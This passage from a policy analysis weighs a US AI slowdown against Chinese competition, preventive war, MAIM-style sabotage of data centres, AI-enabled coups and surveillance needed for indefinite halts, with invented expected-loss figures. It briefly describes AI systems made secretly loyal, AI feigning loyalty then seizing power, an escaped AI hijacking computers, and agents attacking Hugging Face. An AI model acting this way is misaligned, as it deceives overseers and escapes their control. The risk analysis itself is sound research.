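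That is a hostile description of a strategy that many American supporters of pacing openly favour. Beijing could easily see the strategy as racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a racing country's two priorities are to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Amodei's plan drops the first and keeps the second. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

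Three days after its editorial, the Global Times extended the accusation to Amodei's opponents. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. If Chinese leaders believe this, American restraint will earn little goodwill. But a newspaper editorial is not a policy decision, and state media have propaganda reasons to make this claim.

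Chinese officials do take some AI dangers seriously. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But Vesti.bg reports that he was worried about misuse that threatens political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. Those concerns lead to tight control of AI inside China, which Beijing treats separately from international competition. They don't imply the fear of runaway AI that would raise *C* in the game.

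The Global Times came closer to expressing that fear when it warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Because the newspaper was arguing against chip controls, its warning shows that Beijing knows the argument about loss of control but doesn't show that Beijing accepts it.

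The episode is therefore good evidence that China will reject a slowdown that comes with tighter chip controls. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown without them, because nobody has offered China one.

### How the response changes the estimate

The earlier calculation gave China about a 73 percent chance of coming out ahead after the twelve-month slowdown, assuming it did not deliberately change its effort. If it does, the same weights for the American lead and for copying give the following results.

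| China's response during the year | Chance that China finishes ahead |
|---|---|
| It halves its speed | 20% |
| It doesn't change its effort | 73% |
| It speeds up by a quarter | 85% |

If only American developers slow down, a reasonable guess is a 10 percent chance that China halves its speed, a 65 percent chance that it doesn't change its effort and a 25 percent chance that it speeds up. Halving is unlikely because Beijing responded with hostility and is interested in industrial growth. Speeding up is more likely because the slowdown would give China a chance to lead, but a shortage of chips limits how fast it can go. With these weights, China finishes ahead about 70 percent of the time, so the range of 40 to 80 percent doesn't need to change.

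The response matters more for the low end of that range, which assumes that chip controls cut the chance to 43 percent. If the controls also provoked a national effort that made Chinese developers a quarter faster, the chance would return to about 70 percent. An assessor who counts the benefit of chip controls should also allow for that reaction and put the chance that China slows down voluntarily close to zero.

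A deal could change the estimate much more. If a deal made it 50 percent likely that China would halve its speed and only 10 percent likely that it would speed up, the chance of China finishing ahead would fall to about 48 percent, even without new chip controls.

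## Assessing whether a decisive lead would start a war

A government that fears losing an AI race could also start a preventive war, attacking its rival now because it expects to be weaker later. Many historians think a similar fear influenced Germany in 1914, when its generals expected Russia's army to be too strong for them by about 1917. China might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive lead, and the United States might attack if a slowdown let China get close to one. A slowdown makes the first war less likely and the second more likely, so an assessor has to compare the two risks.

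### Why a promise doesn't remove the danger

War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree on terms that reflect their relative strength. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they may fail to agree even if neither misjudges the other. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

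Suppose China and the United States are competing for influence in East Asia, and that all of this influence, now and in the future, is worth 1. Whether China attacks depends on four quantities:

- *p*₁ is America's chance of winning a war now.
- *p*₂ is its chance of winning after AI has made it stronger.
- *c* is what a war would cost China, as a share of the whole prize.
- *δ* is the share of the prize's value that lies after the change in power.

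For China, a war now is worth 1 − *p*₁ − *c*. To prevent it, the United States could let China have everything until the change in power, which is worth 1 − *δ*. After the change, it will concede only what China could still gain by fighting, 1 − *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. As long as it isn't negative, China attacks if

1 − *p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *δ*) + *δ*(1 − *p*₂ − *c*), which simplifies to *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > (1 − *δ*)*c*.

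With *p*₁ = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.9, a war now is worth 0.4 to China. If AI will raise America's chance of winning to 70 percent, the most generous peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to China, so China attacks. It would also attack if AI would raise America's chance to anything above about 57 percent. Tripling the cost of war raises this threshold to only 59 percent, because a costlier war also weakens China's threat to fight later. If AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, China can expect to keep nothing afterward, and even the most generous peace is worth only 0.1.

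A lead that takes decades to build is much less dangerous than one that an intelligence explosion creates in months. If America's chance of winning rose from 50 percent by only two points a year, China would have no reason to attack in any given year. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, warns that comparisons with the atomic bomb may exaggerate how quickly superintelligence would have an effect. If armed forces needed years to make use of it, a rival would have less reason to attack early.

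### What an attack on data centres would have to achieve

In Fearon's model, the change in power is certain without a war, and a war now prevents it. An attack on data centres might fail to stop the American project. Even if it succeeded, it could lead to nuclear retaliation, because it would leave America's nuclear forces intact.

Let *d* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that its rival's lead will become lasting domination, and *V* how bad the attacker thinks that would be. Let *s* be the chance that the attack prevents domination, *K* how bad the attack would be if the conflict stays non-nuclear, *r* the chance that it leads to nuclear war, and *N* how bad a nuclear war would be. The attack is worth making if *s* × *d* × *V* > *K* + *r* × *N*, so *d* must exceed (*K* + *rN*)/(*sV*). The figures below are invented, with *N* at 100 and *V* at 50.

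| Attack | Chance that it works | Cost without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war | Worth making if domination is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tampering with training | 10% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 6% |
| Open cyberattack on power and cooling | 20% | 1 | 1% | 20% |
| Missile strikes | 50% | 5 | 5% | 40% |
| Missile strikes with a higher nuclear risk | 50% | 5 | 10% | 60% |

If the missile strikes in the last row had only a 25 percent chance of working, they would not be worth making even if domination were certain. An earlier estimate put the chance of a narrow Chinese lead becoming lasting domination at 1 to 10 percent. On these figures, an American government that agreed with that estimate might consider secret sabotage, but bombing would be a terrible choice.

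Physical attacks can put a data centre out of action. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often vulnerable, since disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large group of computers offline. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that an Amazon data centre in Bahrain had power and connection failures during Iranian strikes in March 2026.

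Stopping a whole country's AI programme is much harder. By the formula used earlier, destroying half of America's computing power would shorten its lead by only about 3¼ months. China would have to destroy about 94 percent of that computing power to eliminate America's 16-fold advantage. An American strike might do more damage if a Chinese project had pooled the country's chips in a few places, but it would carry the same nuclear risk.

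### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They say no great power will let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival would dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone if it lost control.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly degrade training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If each government knows that the other can do this, neither gains by making an all-out bid for superintelligence. They think the AI powers are already in this position.

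The threat can deter only if each side knows enough about the other. The state making the threat must know where the important projects are, roughly how advanced they are, and whether an attack could still stop them. The state it wants to deter must know what would provoke an attack and believe that the attack would work.

If MAIM's threat of sabotage worked, an American slowdown would be much less dangerous, because the United States could sabotage a Chinese rush to build superintelligence. The slowdown would also be less necessary, because neither country would dare to race. So an assessor who relies on MAIM to protect a slowdown should also assume that MAIM would limit racing.

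### Detection, red lines and dispersed computing

Critics of this plan include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, David Abecassis in *Refining MAIM*, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The main doubts are about what a government could detect, at what point it would act, and whether sabotage could stop work spread over many sites.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are being used to serve customers or to design the next generation of AI. Even the owner may not know what is happening inside. OpenAI, for example, was slow to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A foreign government would need spies or hackers to learn more, and AI companies are trying to keep both out. Better security protects models from theft, but it also makes it harder for a rival government to judge whether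 it is in danger.

AI improves a little with every model, so a rival's approach to superintelligence is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. A government that waits for proof that its rival is close may wait too long, and one that acts early may attack an ordinary commercial project. Under nuclear deterrence, each side can wait because its weapons would survive an attack and let it retaliate, but under MAIM, a state that waits could lose its only chance to act.

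Dispersed computing weakens the threat of attack. A company can spread training over several sites and copy a finished model to many others, so an attacker would have to act before training ended and hit enough sites at once. Secret sabotage might go unnoticed or look like an ordinary fault. It could then delay a project, but the government wouldn't know it was being warned to stop.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that the arrangement needs maintenance. They want governments to spell out which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres away from cities to limit deaths, and make projects more transparent, perhaps through inspections. These measures would help with detection and red lines but much less with dispersed computing, and they require cooperation between governments that are threatening each other.

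Under nuclear deterrence, the uncertainty was mostly about how a state would respond to an attack. Under MAIM, it is also about whether anything has happened that calls for a response. This difference weakens one reply a defender could make, that nuclear deterrence also left a good deal unclear and still prevented a war between the superpowers.

Sabotage could also become routine without deterring anyone. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), mutual cooperation brings the highest growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. That would hurt both economies, and every operation would carry some risk of escalation.

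*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Resilience conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if both countries' projects stay vulnerable. It gives a rival less reason to attack a project, but it also makes the threat of attack a weaker deterrent to reckless development.

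The objections show that MAIM would be an unreliable deterrent, but preventive attacks could still be likely, because a government may attack on poor evidence if it is frightened enough.

### How beliefs about AI affect the risk

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash set out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and apply them to AGI, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND, an American research organisation, published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, the paper concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

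The two models above show that the case for attacking depends on what a leader expects AI to do. A leader who expects only modest growth has almost nothing to gain by attacking. The case becomes much stronger if the leader expects a sudden and permanent change in military power and thinks a strike could prevent it. These expectations could lead to war even if they were false. Leaders who share Fearon's doubts about whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence have a good reason not to attack, but other leaders may not be persuaded.

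Import AI points out that telling policymakers how much AI could change the world may help them prepare, but may also raise the chance of a preventive attack. When American officials say that losing the AI race would make everything else irrelevant, Chinese leaders hear the same warning. Simply staying silent wouldn't solve the problem, though, because leaders who first heard of the danger during a crisis would have little time to think.

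Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes three ways to avert an attack. A state can protect its projects so that a strike would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival. In the second model, protection lowers *s*, a threat of retaliation raises *K* or *r*, and reassurance lowers *d*. Threats work poorly against secret sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. A slowdown might reassure a rival, but only if the rival can see it.

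### What Stokes asks the United States to plan for

In most discussions of preventive attack, China is the attacker. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China were ahead. One of his recommendations is that officials run a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might try to prevent a Chinese AGI.

He discusses several kinds of intervention, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres, possibly before China had finished its AGI. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but describes bombing as the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. He also wants the United States to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China gets it first.

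Stokes asked the government to study strikes as one possibility, but some press reports turned this into a call for bombing. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as his advice, although the article quotes his warning about escalation. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) has a more careful headline but begins by describing the idea as to "simply bomb" China's data centres. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, also says that CNAS suggested strikes.

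Planning can still make war more likely if it frightens the other side. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* compared the discussion to terrorism, stressed CNAS's ties to official Washington, and warned that such ideas could become government policy. A Chinese planner who took that warning seriously might hide or disperse data centres, making it harder for Americans to see what China was doing. But American officials might also learn from an exercise how badly a strike could go before they had to decide in a crisis.

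In the proposal, Stokes seriously considers an American attack as a possible response to a Chinese lead. Although the proposal is a think tank's recommendation and not government policy, it supports the claim that a slowdown could cause a war by letting China get ahead.

Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. An American government that accepted this argument would have time to catch up before it considered a military strike.

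### Taiwan's chip factories

China could damage American AI without attacking American territory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs, and its most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan. A blockade or invasion of the island could cut off the supply.

A blockade would be a slow way to stop an AI project, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. Even if the loss of new chips eventually halved American computing power, it would shorten the lead no more than bombing half the data centres would. A blockade would therefore do little to stop a superintelligence project a few months from success. China would gain more by acting early, when it was less certain that it needed to.

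China would also lose chips, because the American chips it relies on depend heavily on Taiwanese factories too. The tighter American chip controls become, the less China would lose if production halted. If the controls also widened the American lead, they would give China more reason to act.

The Chinese government claimed Taiwan long before AGI was a concern, and it would still do so if AI progress stopped. The AI race is therefore more likely to affect the timing of a crisis over Taiwan than to be its only cause. If China used Taiwan as leverage in the AI race, the United States might respond with force, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

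### Kreps's case for moving faster

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that faster development could make war less likely. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she says the danger is greatest before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend. They assume the worst and build up their own forces, which frightens their rivals in turn. Her example is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

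She also expects AGI to help governments avoid mistakes. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect each side and show leaders consequences they had missed. Countries could keep their own systems but agree on common rules for testing and for presenting results. If their forecasts were similar, they could more easily predict each other's reactions.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, even if companies keep their designs secret. Tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use could provide some of this information. But she admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival stayed secretive. A race gives both countries more reason to be secretive.

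Miles Brundage makes the opposing case in the same collection. He thinks fierce competition encourages developers to neglect safety and security, and that the pace of change makes international crises likely. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. That fear would be more likely if AI advanced too fast for governments to understand.

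Fearon's commitment problem is a more fundamental difficulty for Kreps, because it can cause war without any misunderstanding. In the example above, China attacks because it knows exactly how strong the United States is and will become. Better forecasts could even make a preventive war more likely by turning a vague fear into near certainty. Openness reduces the risk of wars caused by misjudgement, but it doesn't give a declining state a way to protect itself from a rival that will soon be able to do as it likes.

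One clear advantage of speed is that it leaves a rival less time to prepare an attack, but it also leaves less time to negotiate. Kreps's argument is a reason to expect the twelve-month slowdown to add another year of uncertainty about who is ahead. Inspections or regular disclosure of computing power could make that year less dangerous than a shorter period of secret racing.

### Which way the risk of war points

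The earlier weights for the American lead and China's dependence on copying can show how the twelve-month slowdown would change the balance. The first column covers the case where the lead stays within its present range of four to nine months.

| Position after a year | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead by more than two months | 100% | 5% |
| Neither side ahead by more than two months | 0% | 53% |
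| China ahead by more than two months | 0% | 42% |

Let *a* be the chance of war if the United States stays more than two months ahead, *t* the chance if the two countries are nearly tied, and *b* the chance if China is more than two months ahead. The slowdown lowers the risk of war if 0.05*a* + 0.53*t* + 0.42*b* is less than *a*. If a near tie is half as dangerous as an American lead, the slowdown helps as long as a Chinese lead is less than about 1.6 times as dangerous as an American one. If a near tie is just as dangerous, the slowdown helps only if a Chinese lead is less dangerous than an American one.

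A near tie is probably somewhat safer than a clear lead for either side. A country that still expects to win has little reason to start a war, and one that is only a month behind can hope to copy or overtake its rival. But a single discovery could suddenly put one side far ahead and leave the other only days or weeks to decide how to respond. A near tie would be most dangerous if both countries thought an intelligence explosion was about to begin.

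China has trailed the United States in AI since at least 2023 without attacking, and it can stay close by following American work. That record is less reassuring about a future in which AI is much more powerful, American defences stop China from copying that work, and Chinese leaders think they are about to lose for good.

A Chinese lead would be a greater shock in Washington, and the United States has more ability to strike distant targets. But the United States could instead end its slowdown and use its far larger supply of chips to catch up, an option that China lacks today and that is much safer than attacking a nuclear power. American officials decided against a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A government would need a very strong reason to take the greater risk of attacking now.

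A reasonable guess is that a near tie is about three-quarters as dangerous as the present American lead, and a Chinese lead about one and a quarter times as dangerous. On that guess, the slowdown leaves the risk of war almost unchanged, at 97 percent of what it would otherwise be. If a near tie could be anywhere from half to one and a half times as dangerous as the American lead, and a Chinese lead anywhere from three-quarters to twice as dangerous, the risk with the slowdown is between about 0.6 and 1.7 times the risk without it.

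The chance of a major war over AI is harder to estimate than these ratios. If it is 2 percent without the slowdown, a defensible estimate is that the slowdown changes it by between −0.7 and +1.4 percentage points, with a central estimate of about zero. The 2 percent is a judgement that reflects the strength of nuclear deterrence and the possibility that frightened leaders will ignore it. Starting from 4 percent instead would double both ends of the range.

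A three-month slowdown is easier to judge, because it would leave the United States ahead even if its lead is only four months. It would produce a near tie about a quarter of the time and would almost never produce a Chinese lead. With *a* at 2 percent and the same range for *t*, it would change the chance of war by at most about a quarter of a percentage point in either direction.

The order of events could matter more than the length of the slowdown. Some supporters of pacing want the United States to widen its lead first and slow down later. During the first stage, China would see its chances decline and its ways of catching up disappear. The United States could promise to slow down afterwards and not to use its advantage to dominate. But China could not enforce that promise, and Fearon's model shows how unenforceable promises can fail to prevent a war.

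## Counting the dictatorships that need no foreign rival

A country can lose its freedom through AI without losing a race or a war. The people who run its most advanced AI project, or the officials who control that project, could use AI to seize power at home. A worldwide halt to AI development carries a different danger, because the governments enforcing it might need powers they never give back.

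### How a few people could take over

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three new dangers that could arise once AI surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy. These dangers make each other worse.

Loyal AI systems could help someone seize power, as well as keep a dictator in power by replacing people who might defect. A leader could end up with such systems without plotting anything. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first.

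A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could also order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make its successors secretly loyal to him too, and some of those might end up running military equipment.

The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies keep new models to themselves for a few months before releasing them. In an intelligence explosion, those months could create an enormous gap in capability between unreleased and public models, and perhaps only a few executives or officials would have access to the best ones.

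The plotters would need to control only part of an army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. The plotters might also manage without an existing army. In another scenario, a company automates its research and then factory work, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge robot workforce. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones and takes over the capital.

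This route to dictatorship has fewer obstacles than going from a Chinese lead to world domination. Nuclear weapons may deter a foreign conqueror, but they don't protect Americans from someone who takes over the American government and its arsenal. A coup leader who then wanted to rule other countries would still face their nuclear weapons.

A coup would belong in the table's row for loss of control if the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal to the new ruler and later took power for themselves.

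### Democracies and companies on Amodei's list

Warnings about AI tyranny are often about China. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also puts the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize or abuse power. But he puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries that merely have large data centres third, and AI companies fourth.

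He fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation and bypass the safeguards that stop democracies from turning their armed forces on their own citizens.

Forethought is more worried about companies than Amodei is. It names the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. Amodei, who admits that discussing this is awkward for him as the head of an AI company, argues that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that most of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious. His argument is a good reason to worry less about companies today, but it becomes weaker if AI systems can do the work without human employees who might notice and report it.

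Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic enemies. That rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, which existing law may not be enough to prevent. He thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to map citizens' loyalties. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic has a defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplies its models through Palantir, a data company whose software helps the immigration authorities track migrants. According to the article, this doesn't really break Amodei's rules, but his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

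### How racing and slowing down change the risk

A race makes a coup easier in several ways. Fear of a rival may lead generals to buy autonomous weapons before anyone has tested whose orders the weapons follow. It may also lead politicians to merge the leading companies into one national project, as a commission set up by Congress has already proposed.

Forethought thinks a single project would greatly increase the danger. Nobody outside it would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties, and the project's own AI auditors might be disloyal too. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models. If the government and the army bought all their AI from it, one hidden flaw could compromise all of their systems. But a single project could also reduce racing between companies, invest more in safety and guard its models better against theft. Forethought advises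 against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Its proposed safeguards fall into three groups:

- Rules: AI systems should refuse to help with a coup or with creating secret loyalties, and no one person should command enough military AI to take over.
- Technical checks: outside auditors should examine models and their training data, and security should stop even a chief executive from tampering with them.
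- Shared power: armed forces should buy AI from several independent developers, and legislators from all major parties should know what the strongest systems can do.

A leader bent on seizing power could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract by itself, and that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance came up.

A slowdown would give legislators and companies more time to put the safeguards in place. Slowing development itself would delay the dangerous capabilities for everyone. If companies instead keep developing and only delay releases, they give up less of the lead over China, but insiders have the strongest models to themselves for longer.

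### Barnett on a halt with no end date

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that an indefinite halt would probably do more harm than good. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose one, counting only restrictions that had no fixed end and delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

He thinks a temporary halt could easily become an indefinite one. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. A halt on AI could be extended in the same way, because regulators might wait decades for proof that a system isn't hiding its intentions. But not every moratorium lasts. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

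The next problem would be keeping every country in the halt. Any country that broke it might become extremely rich, and governments can't even get rid of tax havens, which offer a much smaller reward. Barnett thinks a long halt would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. It would also require more and more surveillance. He estimated that human-level AI might eventually take only about $1 million of computing at 2023 prices. To stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, governments would have to police work that people are normally free to publish. He concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he admits he is uncertain.

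Critics replied that governments would give up the halt rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett answers that a halt is a bad goal either way, because it would either fail or become oppressive. But these outcomes are alternatives, so an assessor shouldn't count the full harm of both against a halt. For example, a halt that collapses after eight years doesn't leave a police state behind.

Some long bans have worked without a police state. The ban on nuclear tests above ground dates from 1963, and many countries have banned human cloning. But breaking those bans wouldn't make a country rich, so they are easier to keep than a ban on AGI would be.

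### Thiel on fear and world government

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, makes a similar argument in religious language. In an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he discussed two early twentieth-century novels in which the Antichrist becomes ruler of the world, neither of which explains convincingly how. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would do it by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering frightened people "peace and safety". He said that stopping AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay by Thiel and Wolfe, returns to the idea of a totalitarian peace that comes before the apocalypse.

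He thinks people should worry about both dangers but much more about the world state, because hardly anyone worries about it now. That is a reason to give it more attention, but it doesn't show that a world state is more likely or worse than a catastrophe.

Fortune (2026) objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel. His interests are a reason to check his claims, but don't make them false. A more serious problem is that racing carries the same danger, because fear of China can also persuade people to hand over power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president puts all frontier AI under a new agency, citing national security, uses it to win elections and pursue his opponents, and finally dissolves the legislature.

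### How long governments could rely on inspecting large clusters

Governments could enforce a halt today without monitoring anyone's keystrokes, because training a frontier model takes a very large cluster of advanced chips, which is hard to hide. Under a treaty, each government could inspect the large clusters on its own territory. The "off switch" that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes depends on this kind of control. Supporters compare it to nuclear inspections, which track uranium and plutonium without watching everyone who uses electricity.

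The comparison gets worse with time, because AI needs less computing as methods improve, while physics roughly fixes how much nuclear material a bomb needs. Barnett cites a very uncertain estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halves about every nine months. A halt would probably slow this progress, because researchers could no longer test new methods on a large scale. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 of today's chips to train when the halt begins (an invented figure).

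| Time since the halt began | Chips needed if the number halves every 9 months | Chips needed if it halves every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40,000 | 79,000 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| 10 years | 10 | 10,000 |
| 20 years | Less than one | 1,000 |

If inspectors can reliably find clusters of 1,000 chips or more, this kind of enforcement works for about five years in the faster case and about twenty in the slower one. Better chips would shorten both periods. If computing power per dollar also doubled every two and a half years, a training run that initially costs $1 billion would cost $1 million after about six years in the faster case. The halt would therefore also have to limit chip production, which is easier to control than research because few factories make advanced chips.

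A secret project with ten chips would be less dangerous than a company with a million, because it could run only a few copies of its AI. But an AI that escaped could hijack other computers, so governments couldn't ignore small projects. Once small clusters were dangerous too, governments would have to either end the halt or watch many more people.

A halt would also be dangerous from the first day if governments banned private frontier AI but kept an official project running, because the project's leaders would have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about.

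### What this adds to the running example

The twelve-month slowdown by American developers adds almost nothing to the danger of oppressive enforcement, because nobody has to police other countries. Congress could extend the slowdown, but every extra month would shrink the American lead further, so most of the pressure would be to end it. An assessor can put the added risk below 0.1 percentage points and leave it out of the sum.

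The slowdown's effect on the risk of dictatorship at home is less clear. Forethought calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but gives no figure. As a rough judgement, the chance of a lasting AI-enabled seizure of power in the United States is 1 to 5 percent without a slowdown. An extra year might remove a tenth of that risk if Congress and the companies used it to adopt the safeguards. It might add a tenth if companies kept stronger models to themselves or the government used the slowdown to take control of them. The change is therefore between −0.5 and +0.5 percentage points. A central estimate of −0.1 seems reasonable because the slowdown in the example delays development as well as releases, though Congress might not use the time.

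An open-ended worldwide halt would keep coup-capable AI out of everyone's hands while it held, provided that governments didn't exempt themselves. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the halt outlasts the period when inspecting large clusters is enough to enforce it. Suppose there is then a 20 percent chance that governments tighten surveillance instead of ending the halt, and a one-in-three chance that this produces an oppressive regime that people can't easily remove. The overall risk of such a regime would be about 3 percent, though anything from 1 to 10 percent is defensible.

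A treaty that expired after five years unless its members renewed it would lower the first of those probabilities considerably. Barnett's German example suggests that governments might renew it anyway, so the treaty should also state in advance what evidence of safety would end the halt.

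## Combining the estimates, and how advocates do it

The worked example at the start multiplied the change in each outcome's probability by how bad that outcome is, then added the results. This is an expected-loss test, and a negative total favours restraint. With only two outcomes, an assessor can calculate a break-even point instead of assigning exact severity scores.

### The break-even for two outcomes

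Suppose restraint lowers the risk of losing control by *m* percentage points and raises the risk of rival domination by *d* points. Let *E* be how bad extinction is, taking that as the result of losing control, and let *D* be how bad domination is. Restraint wins if *m* × *E* is greater than *d* × *D*. Dividing both sides by *d* × *E* gives the condition

*m*/*d* > *D*/*E*.

The left side contains only probabilities and the right side only severities. Two people who disagree about how bad Chinese domination would be can therefore work out the left side together and then check whether their disagreement matters.

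Suppose a slowdown cuts the risk of losing control from 10 percent to 7 percent and raises the risk of rival domination from 2 percent to 6 percent. Then *m*/*d* is 3/4, so restraint is the better choice only if domination is less than 75 percent as bad as extinction. The slowdown is therefore worthwhile for someone who thinks domination is half as bad, but not for someone who thinks the two are equally bad. On a scale where extinction scores 100 for badness, the threshold for domination is 75. It rises to 77.5 if avoiding both disasters leads to an American-led future that scores 10, as in an earlier example.

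The formula applies only if restraint lowers one risk and raises the other. If it lowers both, it wins however bad each outcome is.

### Adding war and dictatorship at home

With four outcomes, the assessor has to put every severity on one scale. The figures below are invented, and they extend the example above.

| Outcome | Without the slowdown | With it | Severity | Change × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
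| Loss of control | 10% | 7% | 100 | −300 |
| Rival domination | 2% | 6% | 60 | +240 |
| War | 2% | 3% | 30 | +30 |
| Dictatorship at home | 3% | 2.5% | 60 | −30 |
| Total | | | | −60 |

The slowdown comes out slightly ahead. An analyst can test how secure this result is by changing one input at a time until the total reaches zero.

| Input | Value used | The slowdown loses if the value is |
|---|---|---|
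| Fall in the risk of losing control | 3 points | Below 2.4 points |
| Rise in the risk of rival domination | 4 points | Above 5 points |
| Severity of rival domination | 60 | Above 75 |
| Change in the risk of war | +1 point | Above +3 points |
| Change in the risk of dictatorship at home | −0.5 points | Above +0.5 points |

The answer is most sensitive to the estimate of how much the slowdown helps safety work. An error of just over half a point in that estimate would reverse the answer, while the estimate for war would have to be wrong by more than two points. An assessor with limited time should spend it on the inputs that could plausibly be wrong by enough to change the answer.

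### The sum for the twelve-month slowdown

The earlier estimates for the running example can go into the same table. If a slowdown delays the dangerous level by about ten months, with a total risk of 10 percent and two years left, the risk of losing control falls by about 0.9 points. China has about a 70 percent chance of finishing the year ahead, and a narrow lead has about a 3 percent chance of becoming lasting domination, so the risk of Chinese domination rises by about 2.1 points. This slightly overstates the rise, because China could also achieve domination without a slowdown.

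| Outcome | Central change | Range | Severity (invented) | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | −0.9 | −3 to −0.1 | 100 | −90 |
| Lasting rival domination | +2.1 | +0.4 to +8 | 60 | +126 |
| War | 0 | −0.7 to +1.4 | 30 | 0 |
| Dictatorship at home | −0.1 | −0.5 to +0.5 | 60 | −6 |
| Total | | | | +30 |

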